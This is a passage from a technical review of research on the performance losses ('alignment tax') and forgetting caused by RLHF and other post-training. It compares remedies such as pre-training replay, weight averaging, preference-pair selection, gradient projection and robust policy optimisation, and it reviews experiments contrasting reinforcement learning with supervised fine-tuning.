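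After PPO, the models scored below GPT-3 on four public tests: SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (picking the sensible ending to a short description) and French-to-English translation. These losses occurred even though the training included a KL penalty of ordinary strength towards the SFT model. Since the comparison is with GPT-3, the losses also include any damage from SFT.

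### Mixing pre-training text back in

OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pre-training}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first expectation is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second continues pre-training on text $z$ from the original corpus during the reinforcement learning. The coefficient γ sets its weight, and γ = 0 gives plain PPO. Apart from a constant, this second term is a forward KL from the pre-training text to the model. It limits how much the model changes on text unrelated to the customers' prompts.

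PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and people liked the answers about as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler option of raising the KL penalty coefficient, β, but the reward dropped significantly, and SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover at any setting. Measuring the KL from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. This is what the theory of the KL penalty would predict.

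In a sweep over γ, one value reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP with little reduction in reward, but the PPO-ptx models still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation.

### Large models lost less

A month later, Anthropic reported a much better result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests. Small models scored much lower after RLHF. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained worked examples.

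A base model given a bare question may not answer in the right form, and worked examples fix that. RLHF probably fixed it too, which would explain why the gain disappeared once the examples were there. The scores with examples are therefore the better measure of forgetting in the large models, and they show almost no loss. Bai and colleagues also found that models already trained on code wrote better programs after RLHF, and they suggest a similar explanation, that RLHF had made the models better at following instructions in general.

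Size can't be the whole reason Anthropic's results look better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's largest model was over three times bigger than Anthropic's. Anthropic also skipped SFT and used different tests. Five of its seven tests were multiple choice, while three of the four on which OpenAI's scores fell require a written answer. TriviaQA, the only test on which Anthropic's large models didn't improve, also requires one. A chatty model can lose points on such tests just because of the form of its answers. HellaSwag doesn't fit this pattern, because it is multiple choice and scores on it still fell at OpenAI but rose at Anthropic.

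Results from newer models partly support the effect of size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. IFEval scores fell from 22.6 to 16.1 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 54.7 to 52.5 in the 3-billion model, and from 64.3 to 63.2 in the 7-billion model. With SFT on safety data, however, the 7-billion model lost the most. The same DPO recipe lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score by 26 points, so the choice of starting model can matter far more than a few billion parameters.

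Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This applies to almost all the remedies below, because researchers tested them on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Comparing the remedies on one model

Lin, Lin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They began with OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pre-training data are public, and applied SFT using shared chatbot conversations. They then trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured how much performance it lost relative to the SFT model, which isolates the effect of the preference stage.

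Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model was trained to reproduce those best answers. The answers come from the current model, as in GRPO, but the other answers are not used in the update.

Over ten rounds, the reward rose while performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested it only once, early in the run, would have concluded that preference training improved it.

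All the remedies involve the same trade-off, because limiting how much the model changes can also limit how much reward it gains. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each remedy and plotted reward against retained ability. One remedy is better than another if it retains more ability at the same reward.

| Remedy | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps a checkpoint from earlier in training | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 rounds |
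| Weight penalty | Adds a cost for moving the weights away from the SFT model | Five strengths each for two measures of distance |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Adds a cost for giving outputs different from the SFT model's | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Subtracts a cost for drift from the reward, in PPO | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
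| Replay | Mixes in random pre-training text | 0.25 to 4 times the preference data |
| Weight averaging | Blends the weights from before and after the preference stage | Blends from all old to all new |

Every remedy reduced forgetting and most lowered reward somewhat, but averaging gave the best trade-off in almost every case. A larger KL penalty helped only partly, and averaging reduced forgetting much more at the same reward.

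Two details of the set-up qualify the ranking. To combine rejection sampling with a remedy, the researchers collected winning answers from a complete run, then trained the SFT model afresh on that fixed collection. Most of the comparison is therefore about off-policy SFT on high-reward answers. The researchers did test the KL penalty on-policy, using PPO, but training was unstable. With β below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, and the researchers kept the best of three runs. The KL penalty may have done poorly partly because PPO was hard to tune.

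### Why averaging works

Weight averaging needs no training at all. With $\theta_0$ for the SFT weights and $\theta$ for the weights after the preference stage, the blended model has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

At α = 0.5, a weight that moved from 0.10 to 0.14 ends up at 0.12. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run.

Part of the benefit of averaging comes from undoing some of the drift. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of RLHF, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL from the starting model. Under that rule, giving up a fifth of the reward gain removes 36% of the KL, and giving up half removes 75%. If forgetting rises with KL, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, giving up a little reward should preserve a good deal of ability. But the same argument applies to early stopping, so it can't explain why averaging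 did better than early stopping.

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging also combines features, the patterns a model picks up in its input. In their simplified theory, two classifiers each rely on $n$ features and share $n_o$ of them. Any feature can fail, so a classifier that relies on more of them is more accurate. If the two tasks are similar, the averaged classifier is as accurate as a single one with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ features. With 20 features each and 10 shared, that is about 27. Sharing no features doubles the number to 40, while sharing all 20 leaves it unchanged. Averaging also gives no gain when the tasks have no labels in common.

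In the theory, averaging never makes either task worse, whereas a real blend loses reward as it approaches the SFT model. The theory also covers only a one-layer classifier, but it led to a testable prediction that averaging should help most in the early layers of a language model, because they handle basic properties of text that both chat and reading comprehension need. The researchers split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, and the same happened with DPO and PPO.

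Heterogeneous model averaging, the layer-wise version, gives each block its own α and searches for the combination with the highest reward while keeping the average α fixed. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it generates answers with the preference-trained model, selects about 2,000 high-scoring ones, and adjusts the α values to maximize the probability of those answers. With three blocks, it learns only three numbers. Six or nine blocks gave a slightly worse trade-off, with higher reward but lower reading comprehension, probably because the method was overfitting to reward.

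The search needs no data from the abilities it is meant to protect, which is useful when a developer doesn't know what the model will lose. A rival method did poorly on common sense when the researchers used labelled reading-comprehension data to choose its blends.

They also applied the layer-wise version to Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained model built on Mistral-7B. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 and common sense from 66.3 to 66.6. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, but with 805 prompts the standard error is about one point, so it is safest to conclude only that the blend did not reduce chat quality. A second Zephyr model, built on Gemma-7B, showed the same pattern with similarly small gains. These figures compare the blend with the preference-trained model, so they don't measure how much of the original loss it recovered.

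The researchers used α = 0.2 for these tests and recommend it as a default, saying it does not reduce reward. Their formula gives the SFT model four-fifths of the weight in this blend. It would be surprising if that usually kept the full benefit of preference training, so the default needs checking on each new model.

### Why a little replay did poorly

Lin and colleagues tested replay by adding random pre-training text to the preference stage, much as OpenAI had. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

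Their explanation is that replay covers too little of the pre-training data. The preference data came to 400 million tokens, and the largest replay setting used four times that, or 1.6 billion tokens, from a pre-training corpus of 1.2 trillion. That is about 0.13% of the corpus (the paper gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another). A random sample contains each subject in roughly its original proportion, so the model trains very little on rare subjects. If one token in 100,000 came from translated text, the sample would include only about 16,000 such tokens.

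OpenAI's results fit this account fairly well. OpenAI found a good value of γ in a sweep that used SQuAD and DROP, the two tests that make up the reading-comprehension score on which replay won here. Translation stayed below GPT-3's level in OpenAI's experiments, and it is also one of the areas where replay lost to averaging here. A developer who wanted to protect translation would probably do better to replay translations than more random text. But developers can only do this if they know which abilities are at risk and have the relevant data, and many who fine-tune someone else's model don't have the pre-training corpus.

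### Leaving out harmful preference pairs

Researchers have since looked for remedies that act on the preference data or the update itself. Two methods from 2026 use DPO, which starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry model then gives a loss on each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

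$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO increases the margin $m$ by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The answer pairs are fixed in advance, so DPO is off-policy. It may cause more or less forgetting than PPO or GRPO would on the same preferences.

Kim and colleagues, whose measure of forgetting $F$ appeared earlier, propose BALIGN, a way to choose which pairs to train on. It gives each pair three risk scores.

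The first uses the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to each answer. A pair gets a high risk score if one answer is much more likely than the other under this measure. If the preferred answer is much more likely, the model learns little from the pair, and if the rejected answer is much more likely, reversing the order requires a large change to the model.

The second is the difference in length. Write $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ for the average change in log-probability per token in the two answers, and $\bar r$ for the mean of those two numbers. The margin then splits into two parts:

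$$m=\bar r\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 increases the margin by 2, although the model has learned nothing about why one answer is better. Large differences in length can therefore cause large updates that carry little information about quality.

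The third score measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with general tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics. The idea is that training on similar text updates the same weights, where old and new training can conflict.

To check the scores, the researchers sorted Anthropic's preference data into five equal groups by each score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one group at a time. $F$ rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 3.48 in the highest-risk group when the data was sorted by the first score, and from 0.38 to 2.19 when it was sorted by length. Vocabulary similarity had no clear effect on forgetting, but the gain in preference accuracy fell from 3.8 points in the least similar group to 1.7 in the most similar.

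BALIGN adds up each pair's scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. The next table gives the results for Llama on the helpfulness data. Preference gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in new pairs.

| Training data | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | Average loss $F$ | Preference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
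| None (starting model) | 84.9 | 80.6 | 66.5 | – | – |
| All pairs | 76.3 | 70.7 | 62.8 | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Random 5% | 83.2 | 80.2 | 59.2 | 2.09 | 3.16 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 85.6 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 0.86 | 4.61 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved most of the improvement in retention, removing 73% as much of the loss as BALIGN did. The figure is 97% for Llama on the harmlessness data and about 60% for Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. With a batch of 128 pairs and three passes through the data, training on all the helpfulness pairs takes about 1,030 steps, and training on 5% takes about 50. Much of the benefit is therefore what one would expect from taking fewer steps.

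The remaining difference in $F$ between BALIGN and random selection is also fragile. It comes mostly from HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, on which BALIGN's model solved nine more. The case for BALIGN is better on preference accuracy, where it beat random selection on both models and both datasets. On harmlessness, the margin was 3.8 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen. But preference accuracy only measures how the model ranks existing answers, not whether people would like the answers it writes.

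### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Sun and colleagues keep all the data and change the update. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, takes small samples of general data and calculates the gradient of the model's loss on each. Moving the weights along such a gradient changes the general loss fastest, while moving at right angles to it leaves that loss unchanged, to a first approximation. The method therefore removes from every safety gradient the part that lies along the general ones:

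$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

where $g$ is the safety gradient and the $u_j$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the general gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the general gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient is (2, −4). Their inner product is −2, so a step that reduces the safety loss would increase the general loss. The projected gradient is (3.2, −2.4), which still reduces the safety loss and has an inner product of zero with the general direction.

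Among all directions that leave the chosen general losses unchanged to first order, the projected direction reduces the safety loss fastest. Even in theory, though, when the safety and general gradients point in similar directions, the projection removes an improvement in general ability that the unprojected step would have brought. The result also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the step it takes from a projected gradient may no longer be at right angles to the general gradient.

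The experiments used 10,000 safety examples. The method computed two general directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, from up to 200 examples each, and recalculated them every five steps during DPO. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and StrongReject tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

| Training | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | StrongReject |
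|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 | 56.6 |
| DPO alone | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 | 97.7 |
| With weight averaging | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.3 | 73.2 |
| With LoRA | 59.0 | 69.6 | 0.6 | 87.4 |
| With general chat data | 64.5 | 71.4 | 2.6 | 57.3 |
| With projection | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 | 85.9 |

This is also an outside test of the older remedies. Averaging, projection and mixing in 10,000 general chat examples all brought IFEval back to about 64. Projection kept 71% of the safety gain on StrongReject, averaging kept 40%, and adding the chat examples kept almost none. The averaging result is for a single blend, so another blend might have balanced instruction following and safety better.

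Projection's advantage is less clear when DPO follows SFT on safety data. Llama then scored 43.3 on IFEval with no remedy, 57.7 with projection, 59.2 with general data and 62.1 with averaging. Projection again kept more of the safety gain than the other two remedies, however. For Qwen2.5-7B, projection raised IFEval from 51.9 to 64.0 but lowered MMLU from 72.1 to 70.6.

In the main result, projection raises Llama's average gain in the two-stage pipeline from 19.7% to 33.0%. This is an average of relative changes on ten tests, so tests with very low starting scores count heavily. On SimpleQA, the model answered 0.3% of questions correctly without projection and 3.3% with it. That three-point increase adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than the entire improvement of 13.2 points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

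The choice of general data determines what the method protects. In tests with Qwen, a helpfulness direction alone left SimpleQA at 1.9, and a truthfulness direction alone raised it to 3.2 but lowered IFEval. The directions also go out of date as the weights change, and without recalculation SimpleQA ended at 1.5. Projection also slows training. An SFT run took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without, though mixing in general data took over four hours. The main experiments cover only SFT and DPO, so they don't establish whether projection works with the noisier gradients of PPO or GRPO.

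### Preparing a model for later training

The remedies described so far protect old abilities during the new training or repair the model right afterwards. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead change the earlier stage so that what the model learns in it will survive ordinary training later. This would suit a developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune and cannot control how they do it.

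Their method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), maximises the lowest expected reward among all policies near the current one:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $Q$ stands for the model after some unknown later training, and ρ limits how far that training moves it, on average over the first stage's prompts. The worst possible $Q$ has a simple form. It multiplies the current probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, which makes low-reward answers more common. Substituting it turns the reward part of the objective into

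$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

When λ is very large, this is the average reward, and FRPO becomes GRPO. A smaller λ penalises inconsistent rewards. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 in 75% of cases and 0 in the rest. GRPO favours the second, which averages 0.75. With λ = 1, the second is worth 0.64, so FRPO favours the first. FRPO uses the same sampled answers as GRPO and adds no significant computation.

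Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether a model would keep its mathematical ability after later training on code. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct final answers, which raised its score from 56.6% to about 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples and measured its coding ability on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks.

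| λ in the mathematics stage | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (no limit on λ) | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

After the code stage, the GRPO model was 14 points worse at mathematics than before its mathematics training. The best FRPO model kept about half of its mathematics gain and scored practically the same as the GRPO model on coding. The 22-point gap between the two models in mathematics is far too large to be chance variation in a 500-problem test.

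The dip at λ = 0.5 suggests that results also vary from one reinforcement learning run to the next. The researchers averaged over three runs of the code stage, which doesn't capture that variation. Their rule for choosing λ without a sweep is to divide the standard deviation of the reward by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Rewards varied about ten times as much in mathematics as in their safety experiments, where the best λ was 0.2, so the rule gives about 2 for mathematics.

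The code stage was fairly mild because it used LoRA. Training all the weights had caused a substantial drop in mathematics, but the table doesn't cover that case. FRPO also makes only the rewarded behaviour more robust. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B for safety and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K. The FRPO model kept its refusals better than the GRPO model. But coding was not part of the reward, and both models' HumanEval scores fell from just over 30% to 24.4%.

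A developer whose pipeline trains a model on mathematics before chat would use FRPO during the mathematics stage. Sabbaghi and colleagues came closest to testing this order when they trained models for safety and then used GRPO to make them more helpful, with preferences as the reward. A smaller λ in the safety stage preserved more of the safety training but left the final model slightly less helpful.

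## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

In 2025, three research groups trained the same models on the same new tasks with SFT and with reinforcement learning, and all three found that SFT caused much more forgetting. They were testing whether reinforcement learning was the cause of the alignment tax, as it had seemed to be when OpenAI and Anthropic both measured the tax after RLHF.

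The usual expectation had been the opposite, that reinforcement learning would lose old abilities faster than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains why theory seemed to predict this. SFT minimises a forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, and a model that minimises reverse KL tends to settle on one kind of answer and drop the others.

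### The same gains with less forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing the correct calls to other software. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct result.

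The experiments measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated tests, including HellaSwag, IFEval and HumanEval, and the robot's forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

A higher learning rate or an extra pass through the data can improve the new skill at the expense of the old ones, so comparing one SFT model with one reinforcement learning model would have been unfair. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with each method and drew a curve through the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, the old scores barely moved as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

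The two methods used similar learning rates, from 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning and from 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, so a lower learning rate can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning forgot less. Larger models didn't fix SFT's forgetting, since versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which also included competition mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, and the researchers again removed incorrect ones. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the raw reward where GRPO uses the advantage.

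| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
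| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On IFEval, SFT improved the models more than GRPO did, which may explain part of SFT's greater forgetting. A larger gain can't explain the result on Countdown, where GRPO improved the models more than twice as much as SFT did and caused no forgetting.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, on seven sets of visual questions in turn. By the end, scores had fallen from their best values by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 2.3 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the SFT model fell from 95.2% to 76.1% and the GRPO model from 95.6% to 93.0%.

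SFT also damaged general knowledge, lowering the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the score after GRPO was 48.3%. Training on all seven tasks in a single SFT stage still gave a score of only 33.2%, so the order of the tasks was not the main cause.

This comparison is less evenly matched than the other two. The SFT learning rate was ten times higher, and only the reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty. GRPO also improved performance less on some tasks. On PathVQA, which asks about medical images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 62.2% with SFT but only to 41.3% with GRPO. With ReMax, one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 12.1 points, nearly as much as with SFT.

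### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues designed a toy task, ParityMNIST, to find out what determines the amount of forgetting, because this required far more training runs than was practical with a language model. In ParityMNIST, a small network is shown a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. The researchers first trained the network jointly on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then trained it on digits alone while tracking its accuracy on clothing.

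The experiment included about 500 runs per method, with different learning rates and training lengths. One version of supervised fine-tuning taught the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digit images, the runs fell on a single curve. The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between new and old accuracy but followed the same curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, and reverse KL did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

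Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. A small learning rate limits this movement, but distance alone is a poor predictor of what the model will forget. The researchers also traced an earlier finding, that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights, to rounding. The number format commonly used in training is too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, the models performed just as well, and the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

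For the language models, the R² was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The relationship is still strong, considering that KL was measured only on prompts from the new task.

If KL determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its training answers keep KL low. The researchers tested this by calculating the labels that would make the network perfectly accurate on digits with the least possible KL. These "oracle" labels preserve the relative probabilities that the starting network gave the correct digits. SFT on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give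 than on the training algorithm.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their two smallest models. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. They also compared two kinds of SFT, one using a larger model's answers and the other using the starting model's own correct answers. In four of those six comparisons, though, the version with the higher KL forgot less.

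Part of this discrepancy may come from the measurements. The KL estimates use only 100 examples, and the correlation pools tasks with very different KL values. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 without losing accuracy elsewhere, while one Qwen model trained with SFT on MMLU lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. Developers can reasonably use KL to compare runs on the same task, but a single limit is unlikely to be safe for every task.

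### Why on-policy training might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning favours solutions with a low KL. Suppose a model samples answers from its current policy $p$ and keeps only the correct ones. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, any policy $q$ that is always correct satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

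The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, the current policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled. Keeping only the correct samples therefore gives the always-correct policy closest to the current one. The theorem treats reinforcement learning as repeated rounds of this filtering, each followed by fitting the model to the result. Under its assumptions, training approaches the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point, among those the model can represent.

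For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and one wrong answer, which it gives with probability 0.2. The closest policy that is always correct gives the two correct answers with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL of 0.22 nats. Training on an SFT dataset that contains only the second correct answer can also make the model always correct, but at a KL of 1.61 nats. SFT moves the model further because the person or model that wrote the data happened to choose an answer that this model rarely gave.

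The proof requires a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and policies that form an exponential family. Neural network policies generally don't form one. The proof also requires every policy to give every answer a nonzero probability, so training can approach a perfect policy but never reach it. Each fitting step must be nearly complete, and the errors across all steps must add up to a finite total.

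Ordinary gradient steps need not meet this last condition. In the example, suppose the model's only weights are the three scores that determine the probabilities. Each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the common answer gains faster than the rare one. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, exact gradient ascent gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.09, whereas the closest policy with the same accuracy would give them 0.74 and 0.25. Gradient ascent therefore ends with a KL of 0.27 nats instead of the minimum of 0.18, still much lower than with the unlucky SFT dataset. The theorem's general point still holds here, but "closest" is too strong.

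The theorem also doesn't cover old tasks. It explains why the policy may stay close to its starting point on the new task's prompts, but the link between that closeness and forgetting comes from the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which the model's possible outputs lie along a line. Old knowledge is a peak in probability on the left, and the new task is a peak on the right. A model with only one peak has to stretch or move that peak to cover the new task, and in this case forward KL causes less forgetting than reverse KL, as is usually expected. When the model covers 90% of the new task, it has lost 64% of its overlap with old knowledge under forward KL and 70% under reverse KL.

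If the model's probability distribution starts with two peaks, training with reverse KL can move the second peak to the new task and leave the first almost untouched. Forward KL moves some probability out of the first peak to cover the new task sooner, and loses 12% of the overlap with old knowledge. A lower learning rate prevents this loss, but the model then fails to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-peak model because they already produce many kinds of text.

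In the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the second peak of the model's distribution. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect against forgetting well when it strengthens something the model can already partly do, but less well when the task is very unfamiliar.

### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

All three groups conclude that the KL penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one in their main experiments. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found similar results except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

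Lai and colleagues found that removing the penalty lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart the later stages several times. When asked to reason before answering, the final model trained without the penalty scored 74.2% on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. The starting model scored 86.6%, and the final model trained with the penalty scored 88.5%. The penalty may therefore protect some general skills while doing little for accuracy on the trained tasks.

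The groups disagree about what causes the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues credit the small KL shift that on-policy training produces. Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data, but they doubt that KL fully explains the effect. Both papers argue against the explanation in the first version of Lai and colleagues' study, from July 2025. Chen and colleagues say it credited a form of regularisation that comes from how the algorithm estimates the advantage, while Shenfeld and colleagues say it credited learning from negative examples, meaning wrong answers that the update makes less likely.

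Shenfeld and colleagues tested negative examples directly by training models on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers |

The on-policy version of REINFORCE retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT at a much lower KL. This is good evidence that negative examples do not explain the lower forgetting, although it comes from one task and one model. The REINFORCE results of Chen and colleagues agree, but in most cases their models learned less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, so they would be expected to forget less anyway.

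In a June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues credit "selective" updates instead. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers get the same reward, so it skips prompts it has already mastered and those far too hard for it. SFT still trains the model towards the written answer in both cases.

Most of the evidence is about learning rather than forgetting. Training on prompts the model never answered correctly eventually lowered accuracy, while prompts it could sometimes answer gave steady progress. In another experiment, the prompts it never answered correctly were removed before training, which left about half the data. If harmful updates from those prompts were an important cause of forgetting, removing them should have reduced it, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. One possible reason is that the model could have learned to answer some of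 the removed prompts later in training.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that neither skipping mastered prompts nor skipping failed ones explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. REINFORCE, which they ran with no advantage estimate, continues to update on prompts the model has mastered, yet it caused little forgetting. The version of SFT that used the starting model's own answers kept only the correct ones, which excluded every prompt the model had failed, yet it caused a great deal of forgetting. The two methods train on correct answers in much the same way, but REINFORCE keeps generating new answers as the model changes, while this version of SFT reuses the original ones.

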